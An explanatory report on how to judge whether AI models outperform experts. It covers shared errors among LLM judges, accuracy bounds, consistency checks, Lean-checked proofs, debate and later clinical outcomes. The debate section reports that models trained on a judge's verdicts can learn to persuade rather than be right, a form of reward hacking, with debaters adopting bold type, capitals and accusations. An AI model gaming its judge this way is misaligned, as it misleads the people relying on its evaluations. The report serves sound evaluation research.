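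Statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Walter and Irwig warned that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, and that an observer may wrongly seem less skilled because the others share errors. In their own example, the X-ray verdicts fit three explanations. Reader 2 may have been worse at spotting pleural thickening, reader 2 may have used different criteria, or readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes.

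With three judges, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven numbers, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. Four judges supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which allows a test, but Walter and Irwig caution that it may miss a real correlation.

Another remedy is to include the correlation in the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* compares four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. The researchers knew from biology that two of the tests, both antibody tests, measure the same process, so they added terms that allow those two tests' errors to be correlated. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* notes that such estimates always depend to some extent on the choice of model. Choosing which errors to link is harder when a neural network disagrees with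 a group of doctors. The doctors may share errors because they trained alike, and including that link favours the network. The network may also share errors with the doctors because it learned from their labels, and including that link favours the doctors.

Analyzing the verdicts alone cannot show which errors judges share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for judges who assess pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. If two judges both accept one claim and reject its opposite, they are either both right or both wrong, and their verdicts are the same in either case. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for judges who give scores. Finding an error common to all the judges requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

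### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly among language models, because they can easily put the same thousands of questions to hundreds of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

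Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. It is still risky to assume that better models will be more independent. Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each key overrated models weaker than the one that supplied it, because their shared mistakes counted as correct, and underrated stronger models, as a fallible expert's key would.

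Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what correlated errors cost a panel. Nine language models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

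effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of a panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

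These questions are often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are only departures from majority opinion. But the correlation was just as high on a test with definite answers, where the nine models were worth 2.0 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people on the sentence tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison unfairly favors people because the answer key was the majority human answer, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. It also doesn't measure how much doctors or other experts make the same mistakes.

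In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported a similar result. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues write the rate at which two judges are wrong together as

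shared error = q₁q₂ + r × √(q₁(1 − q₁) × q₂(1 − q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the judges' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. Lower correlation reduces only the second term. The team tested 15 models by training simple classifiers to read, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type it did not fall at all. Gorbett and colleagues also used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on shared error. On most pairs of models judging film reviews, the true rate was above the supposed ceiling.

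### Bounds on human and model accuracy

Xu and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, without assuming that people err independently. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator, provided that two assumptions hold.

The ceiling uses the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that one annotator's being right makes another no less likely to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and their agreement is at least that high. Averaging over all pairs of annotators gives:

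average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

Annotators who agree on 81% of questions, for example, are right at most 90% of the time on average. If they share mistakes, their agreement rises, which raises this upper limit and makes it harder for a model to exceed. Under this method, shared mistakes therefore can't make the experts look worse than they are or produce a false verdict in the model's favour.

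The proof includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which loosens the ceiling when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a tighter version that leaves out these self-comparisons. The two versions converge as the number of annotators grows, but the proof covers only the looser one.

The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the annotators' pooled answer, such as their majority vote. Agreeing with the pooled answer makes the model right unless that answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that when it is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. On those questions the model is then right at least as often as it agrees with the pooled answer, so its overall accuracy is at least as high as its agreement rate.

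The researchers checked both assumptions on two tasks with known answers. A program drew 100 images for each task, each with 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and ten online workers named the most common colour or shape. The average worker was right 84% of the time on colour and 54% on shape. If one worker was right, another was right slightly more often, at 85% on colour and 59% on shape, as the ceiling requires. The researchers also trained a strong model on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128. On colour, both models were right on every image where the pooled workers were wrong. On shape, the strong model was right on 89% of such images and the weak one on 58%.

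As the theory predicts, the ceiling stayed above the workers' true accuracy and the floor stayed below the models'. The strong model's floor rose above the workers' ceiling with more than four workers on colour and more than six on shape. But the 58% and 89% correspond to 11 and 17 images out of 19, so the weak model's result is hard to tell from a coin toss. The models also learned from generated images rather than the workers' answers, so they could not pick up the workers' mistakes.

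Xu and colleagues then applied the bounds to published results on language tasks. The task in SST-2 is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and the test set has 1,821 sentences with three annotators per sentence. SNLI is a sentence-pair task like the one Kohli used, with 10,000 test items and five annotators per item. The confidence score is a lower limit on the probability that the model beats the average annotator, allowing for the limited number of test items. A score below 0 gives no assurance that the model does better.

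| Task and model | Model's floor | Tighter human ceiling | Proved human ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-large | 94.9% | 93.9% | 96.0% | Below 0 |
| SST-2, StructBERT | 97.1% | 93.9% | 96.0% | 0.62 |
| SNLI, pre-trained transformer | 89.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.93 |
| SNLI, SemBERT | 91.9% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 0.9999 |

On a five-grade version of the film-review sentiment task, the best model's floor was 59.1%, below even the tighter ceiling of 66.0%.

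The confidence scores rely on the tighter ceiling, which the proof does not guarantee. Using the proved ceiling in the same formula lowers SemBERT's score to about 0.7 and StructBERT's to below 0. The scores also depend on both assumptions being true. Even a perfect score would show only that a model is more accurate than the average individual annotator, because the method puts no ceiling on the accuracy of the annotators' pooled answer.

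The assumption behind the floor is especially demanding in a yes-or-no task like SST-2. Because there is only one wrong answer, it requires the model to be right on at least half of the questions where the pooled humans are wrong. Yet much of the dispute is about whether the model is right when it contradicts people. Suppose the pooled humans are right on 90% of questions, and a model has learned all of their mistakes and added errors of its own on another 5%. It agrees with them on 95% of questions, so its floor is 95%, but it is right only 85% of the time. This could easily happen, since sentiment classifiers usually learn from human labels. With three or more possible answers the assumption is less strict, because the model can be wrong more than half the time and still favour the right answer. Caution is still warranted, because in the measurements of language models one tempting wrong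 answer often attracts most of the judges who err.

### What a few verified answers add

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check their assumptions, and Kim and colleagues recommend the same before using one model to grade another. Even a small set can be very useful for comparing two judges if it consists of questions on which they disagree. When two judges give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect which of them is more accurate.

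In the example with two experts who share every mistake, the model disagrees with them on 26% of questions. If the model is 90% accurate and the experts 80%, the model is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the experts are perfect, the model is right in none of them. Verifying that the model was right in even one disagreement would therefore rule out the method's estimate that the experts never err. Checking 50 randomly chosen disagreements would typically show that the model is more accurate by between 3 and 17 percentage points. A random sample of 50 questions from the whole list would include only about 13 disagreements.

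Checking only the disagreements cannot find mistakes that the experts and the model share. To find those, someone must verify the answers on which they agree, which takes more work because such mistakes may be rare. If 100 randomly chosen agreed answers are all right, as many as 3% of all agreed answers could still be wrong. In medicine, cases that both the experts and the model call negative are especially hard to check, because few of those patients have further tests.

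Verified answers can also make biased judges useful. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) describes a simulation that used 100 or 400 human labels to correct the scores of 20 automated judges, all of which measured something other than what people cared about. Even judges whose preferences were the reverse of people's became useful, because comparing their scores with the labels showed that the scores needed to be reversed. The estimates got worse only when the judges measured the wrong thing and were also nearly copies of one another, which roughly doubled the error.

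Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judging model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that would take 1,000 verified answers without the judge still takes at least 500 with it.

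## Checks that need no answer key: contradictions, proofs and debates

To estimate accuracy from agreement, people need several judges who err independently, or some verified answers to correct for the mistakes the judges share. Without either, they can still look for contradictions among a single judge's answers, ask for a proof that a computer can check, or have a second model attack an answer in front of a weaker judge. A contradiction shows that the judge has made a mistake somewhere, but of these checks, only a proof can show that a particular answer is right.

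### Contradictions

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win without surviving the group stage, so at least one figure is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. The figures don't show whether the first is too high, the second is too low, or both.

Contradictions also set an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. If a judge says yes to both a claim and its opposite, exactly one of those answers is wrong. A judge that does this on 20% of such pairs is therefore right on at most 90% of the questions. But a judge that never contradicts itself can still be wrong every time, if it accepts every false claim and rejects its opposite.

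Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for related questions whose true answers must obey some rule, even if nobody knows those answers, and check whether the model's answers obey it. They began with chess, where the best programs are so much stronger than people that nobody can mark a single evaluation. Leela Chess Zero, one of these programs, scores a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The researchers tested four rules:

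- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should hardly change the evaluation.
- Exchanging White's and Black's positions should make no difference to the player whose turn it is.
- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.

They applied the first three rules to 400,000 positions from a database of games and the last to 200,000 randomly generated positions.

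| Rule | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Exchanged positions | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

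Random testing also finds contradictions less often than a targeted search can. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. With rotated and reflected boards, it found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% in a random search of the same version of Leela. Passing every test would prove little, since a program that scored every position as a draw would satisfy all four rules.

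The researchers ran similar tests on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Forecasts of a running total, such as how many people will have climbed Everest, shouldn't fall from one year to a later one. For two events A and B, the chance of A times the chance of B given A should equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's violations exceeded 0.2 in 11% of the tests with opposites, 12.5% with rewordings, 16% with totals or records over time and 59% with conditional probabilities. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut the rate for opposites to 3%, but the rates for rewordings and conditional probabilities did not improve.

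Bail decisions are hard to check because nobody can learn whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions in which the criminal record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the actual suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The other 95% of decisions could still be wrong, because the model had only a few facts about each suspect and could have applied a simple but bad rule consistently.

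### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten rules and measured how bad each violation was by the profit it would guarantee a bettor. A forecaster that gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that compared its probabilities for an event and its opposite. A test counted as failed if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

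More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the link depended on the consistency rule. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Violations of a rule about conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the simple check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the link arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of the ten checks.

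The best current models rarely fail simple tests of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two such tests, one of which checks whether a model rates Bitcoin at least as likely to pass $200,000 as $220,000. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models a harder test, in which they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source is careful. For example, a model might put the chance that the source is careful at 70%, and the chance that its story is true at 90% if the source is careful and 40% if it isn't. These figures imply that the overall chance that the story is true is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%, so the model contradicts itself if it answers 60% when asked for that chance directly.

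Potash asked each question separately, so that the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the figures their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

Because Potash generated the questions from known probabilities, the test also shows how contradictions relate to errors. In all seven models, larger contradictions tended to come with larger errors, so a contradiction is a useful warning about a particular answer. But it didn't show whether to distrust the direct answer or the figure implied by the model's other answers. When Gemini's answers clashed badly, the implied figure was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller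 average error. Answers could also be consistent but inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from the implied figures.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy. They trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and written reasoning on a group of related questions, then revise all the forecasts together. Consistency violations fell by 82–90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the written reasoning. A language model without this training removed every contradiction, but its Brier score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts. Removing a contradiction improves accuracy only if the revision changes the forecast that was wrong, and identifying that forecast takes evidence about the question itself.

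A model can also consistently give the same wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence and sampled ten more answers to each. In models given extra training to make them helpful and safe, 68.4% of these errors were stable, with the same invented name coming back each time. Measuring how much the repeated answers varied in meaning barely separated these models' right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.51). It worked better for models without the extra training (AUROC 0.78).

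### Proofs that a machine can check

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching. Once someone proposes 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer, no matter who found it. A mathematical proof can likewise let a judge confirm a result from a far more capable author, provided the judge can check every step.

Computers can now check proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians for writing such proofs. A human or machine writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow, which requires none of the skill that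 went into finding the proof.

Formal proofs used to take a lot of human work. The one for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

A month later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, faster than people could read them. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that none of the three came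 with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts did. Formalizing the full proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main claim is true, because the code may prove something else. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

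A person must therefore check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. It would be more dangerous to accidentally require a, b and c to be less than 0, because no natural numbers would qualify and Lean would accept a trivial proof that has no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

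Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions that a person must also check. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was an easier case because experts had already vetted a formal statement of it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof, 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the vetted statement. One independently written checker accepted the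 whole proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians could therefore accept the result before anyone had explained the proof's new ideas.

The checking software can also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. One remedy is to run a proof through several separately written checkers. This assumes that the checkers don't share a bug, and the same assumption of independent errors fails for panels of language models. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, depends less on this assumption because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

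### Debate before a weaker judge

Most questions that people put to experts have answers that can't be formally proved. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. Each debater can attack the other's claims. The hope is that a false answer has a weak point and that the opposing debater will show it to the judge. The judge then has to check only that point, which may be possible even for someone who couldn't have answered the question alone.

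Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate beat consultancy in earlier experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When nobody had hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from debaters supplying missing facts rather than from the judge weighing arguments better.

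In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates without hidden information on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong solutions. The judge in one of these three pairings, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself.

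In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense. A critic who names an input on which a program fails gives the judge something to test, not just another opinion that the program is wrong. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

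Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, with 507 participants across five experiments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy started low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. After the debate, people still did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

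Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved accuracy.

If developers use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, a model can learn to persuade the judge without being right, which is a form of reward hacking. The experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggest that debate makes this harder. With a weak judge, training produced the most accurate answers when a critic could challenge the first debater and the first debater could reply. But the first debater also learned to use rhetoric, and its replies came to include bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

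### Diagnoses and sentences

Anyone can run consistency checks on a doctor or a court as well as a model. Two mammograms of the same breast on the same day should get the same verdict, and a defendant should not get a shorter sentence for having a worse criminal record. A failed check is good evidence against the doctor, court or model that failed it. But when a model and an expert disagree about a patient, both may be consistent, and then the check doesn't show which is right.

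A proof can establish only what follows from its stated premises. It could show that a prison sentence is within the legal maximum, or that a drug dose follows from a patient's weight and the official formula. To prove that a sentence is fair, someone would first have to define fairness formally, and people would then dispute that definition. A diagnosis of cancer can't be proved from a mammogram alone, because the same image may come from a woman with cancer or from one without it.

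Debate can help when the dispute depends on a fact the judge can look up. In a sentencing case, a debater might point to a prior conviction that the other side overlooked. Debate can't settle a question of value, such as how much weight deterrence should get.

In the Aberdeen trial, the senior readers dismissed over half of Mia's disputed flags because earlier mammograms showed no change. A critic could have raised that point, and a judge with access to the earlier images could have confirmed it. If a model relies on a pattern that no human can see, a debater arguing for its answer has nothing to show the judge, who must take the claim on trust or wait for a biopsy or a later scan.

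## When later events settle the disagreement

A later scan or biopsy can settle a dispute that argument cannot. Suppose a model flags a mammogram that radiologists call normal, and a tumour appears at the flagged spot four years later. The tumour supports the model's claim, regardless of what anyone sees in the old image. This is *vindication by outcome*, in which people check a model's claim against a later event that does not depend on the experts' reading.

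A tumour later found in one flagged woman proves little, because a model that flags thousands of women will be right about a few by luck. It is more useful to compare how often cancer follows a flag with how often it follows a clear result in similar women. The result also depends on what the model predicted. A later cancer can support a prediction that a woman was at high risk even if the model outlined the wrong part of her breast.

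### Breast cancers that models marked years early

Martiniussen and colleagues' two Norwegian mammography studies, published in 2026, draw on one archive of 130,031 screening examinations from 42,371 women who attended Østfold Hospital between 2008 and 2018. The researchers ran two models on the old images, one commercial and one built by the Norwegian Computing Center. No radiologist saw either model's output during the original screening, so it could not have influenced who received a diagnosis. Two breast radiologists, with 21 and 8 years of experience, then reviewed selected images together, knowing how each case had turned out.

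One study started with 281 women whose cancer was found at screening and who had also attended the two previous rounds, about two and four years earlier. The researchers kept the women whose score from a model was in the top 10% at both earlier rounds. That left 43 women for the commercial model and 47 for the in-house one, or 61 in all, since 29 were in both groups. The researchers then checked whether the model's mark lay on the site of the later cancer in at least one of the two X-ray views.

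| | Commercial model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Women with high scores at both earlier rounds | 43 | 47 |
| Mark on the cancer site four years early | 26 | 27 |
| Mark on the cancer site two years early | 35 | 35 |
| Mark on the cancer site at diagnosis | 42 | 44 |

The numbers rise as diagnosis approaches, as they should if the models respond to a growing tumour. The radiologists knew where each cancer had appeared, yet they classed 23 of the 26 early marks and 24 of the 27 (89% each) as negative or non-specific. They found nothing at the site for 13 of the 23 and 15 of the 24, and these are the best candidates for a perception humans lack. For the other 10 and 9, they could see something but thought it too vague to justify a recall, so the disagreement was about what the sign meant. Hindsight should have made the radiologists more likely to see a tumour, but both worked in the region's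 hospitals and may have been reluctant to fault earlier readings.

In the remaining 17 and 20 women, the model's mark four years before diagnosis was on healthy tissue, and the radiologists found nothing at the site of the later cancer either. A tally of high scores followed by cancer would still count these cases as successes, though the scores may have reflected a general risk or been high by chance.

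Only about one in six of the 281 women had high scores from a given model at both earlier rounds, so the early marks apply to a minority of cancers. The selection of cases also limits the result, because the sample has no interval cancers. These surface between screening rounds, tend to grow faster and leave less time for an early sign.

The other study looks at false alarms. Martiniussen and colleagues identified 252 examinations that both models had scored in the top 5% and both radiologists had read as normal, from women who stayed free of cancer through two more screening rounds (up to six years). They compared a random sample of 120 of these with 120 cancers that both models had also scored in the top 5%.

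In the cancer-free women, the commercial model flagged calcifications (specks of calcium) with no other abnormality in 86 of 120 cases, and the in-house model did so in 81. Only 30 of the 120 cancers appeared as calcifications alone. Another 35 cancers appeared as a mass with spiky edges, but none of the false alarms did. The radiologists scored 76% of the false alarms as plainly normal, and did so more often when they had earlier mammograms to compare (56 of 60) than when they didn't (35 of 60). The two models, like Mia in Aberdeen, could not use earlier mammograms, which probably explains some of these false alarms.

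Calcifications appear both in women who are later diagnosed with cancer and in women who aren't. Of the 61 women in the cancer study, 12 already had them at the cancer site four years before diagnosis. If a few faint specks are marked today, a radiologist can't tell from the mark whether they are an early cancer or one of the many harmless clusters.

Because the researchers chose women by outcome, neither study can show how likely a flag is to be right. Martiniussen and colleagues put the share of false alarms among the top 10% of scores in the whole archive at about 93%. The archive had about 129,000 usable examinations and 947 cancers, so even if every cancer had been among the 12,900 highest scores, about 93% of those scores would still have been false alarms. At that threshold, the figure reflects how rare cancer is and provides almost no information about what the models can detect.

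Following every woman forward is a fairer test. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* followed 116,495 Norwegian women over three screening rounds, using the same commercial model. First-round scores, from four to six years before diagnosis, separated women who would develop cancer from those who would not with an AUROC of only 0.64. Established risk calculators, which use facts such as family history, do about as well. Of the 922 women with scores in roughly the top 1%, 73 (8%) later had cancer, compared with 1.4% of all the women in the study.

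The same data help to distinguish an early sign of a tumour from a general risk. Risk factors such as age or family history should raise the scores of both breasts. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, the median first-round score was 3.7 in breasts that later had a cancer found at screening, 1.2 in the same women's other breasts and 1.1 in women who stayed free of cancer. Most of the early signal was therefore in the breast where the tumour later appeared. The signal was also faint, since a quarter of the breasts that later developed cancer scored 0.6 or less, below the median for women who stayed free of cancer.

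### Weak hearts that the scan did not show

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors usually need an ultrasound scan to find out how strongly the heart pumps. The scan gives the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, trained a neural network to tell from the ECG alone whether the ejection fraction was below about 35%, a sign of serious weakness. On new patients, it correctly classified 86% of the weak hearts and 86% of the others.

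In these cases the model's prediction contradicts a measurement rather than a person's judgement. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (Kim, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10% of the patients the model flagged despite a normal scan developed weak heart function within five years, four times the risk of patients whose ECG the model had cleared. One of the researchers, Dr Friedman, told the Mayo Clinic's news service that the network was presumably picking up "very early, subtle EKG changes that occur before heart muscle weakness".

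König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found nearly the same ratio with a different model. In *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, they applied a network developed on North American and Japanese patients to records from the Heart Center Leipzig. Among patients with a normal first scan, those with a high score had 4.04 times the risk of later weakness. Their absolute risk was still small. During follow-up, 9% of the flagged patients developed a weak heart, compared with 4.2% of all those who started with a normal scan. Only 14.6% of the centre's patients had repeat scans. Doctors had ordered these for their own reasons, probably more often for patients who were getting worse.

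*Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,007 patients in London who were followed for two years after an ECG taken with a special stethoscope. The researchers analysed the ECGs with a version of the Mayo Clinic network. Of the 832 patients with normal scans, the network had flagged 206, and 20.4% of those died, compared with 9.6% of the rest. After adjustment for age, kidney disease and other known risks, the flagged patients' risk of death was 1.59 times that of the rest. Each patient had only one scan, so the study cannot show whether their hearts had weakened.

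At least three things could explain these results: a cutoff that makes correct flags look like errors, a general sign of poor health, and the early detection that Friedman proposed.

The cutoff accounts for many of the apparent mistakes. In the original study, 59% of the false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, according to Kim and colleagues, so those hearts were weak but not weak enough to count as positive. The cutoff accounted for a smaller share in a Korean study of routine health check-ups. Rhee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, counted 348 false positives in 60,711 examinations. Their figures imply that about 65 of these (19%) had an ejection fraction above the study's cutoff of 40% but no higher than 50%. But the cutoff cannot explain the fourfold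 risk, because that figure concerns patients whose scans were normal. In Leipzig, the score still predicted later weakness after the researchers adjusted for starting ejection fraction, age and sex, so the risk was not just a result of flagged patients starting near the bottom of the normal range.

The London deaths suggest that the network partly detects poor health in general. *Comprehensive clinical application analysis of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms* compares models trained to detect different heart valve diseases, and its results suggest the same. The diseases were only weakly to moderately correlated, at 0.06 to 0.49, but the models' predictions were correlated at 0.58 to 0.84. The models were largely flagging the same people, often those with irregular rhythms or other abnormal ECGs.

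If general ill health were the whole explanation, flagged patients should have similar increases in the risk of many bad outcomes. *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* tested a model on patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring. Patients with a high score had 1.87 times the risk of death but 12 times the risk of a newly weak heart, which suggests early detection, at least in these patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* examined the same condition and found that 38% of patients with false positives later had a weak heart, compared with 8.5% of those the model had correctly cleared. However, half the patients had less than four months of follow-up. Hearts can weaken that fast, but some of the first scans may have missed a weakness that was already there, and in those cases the model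 was right from the start.

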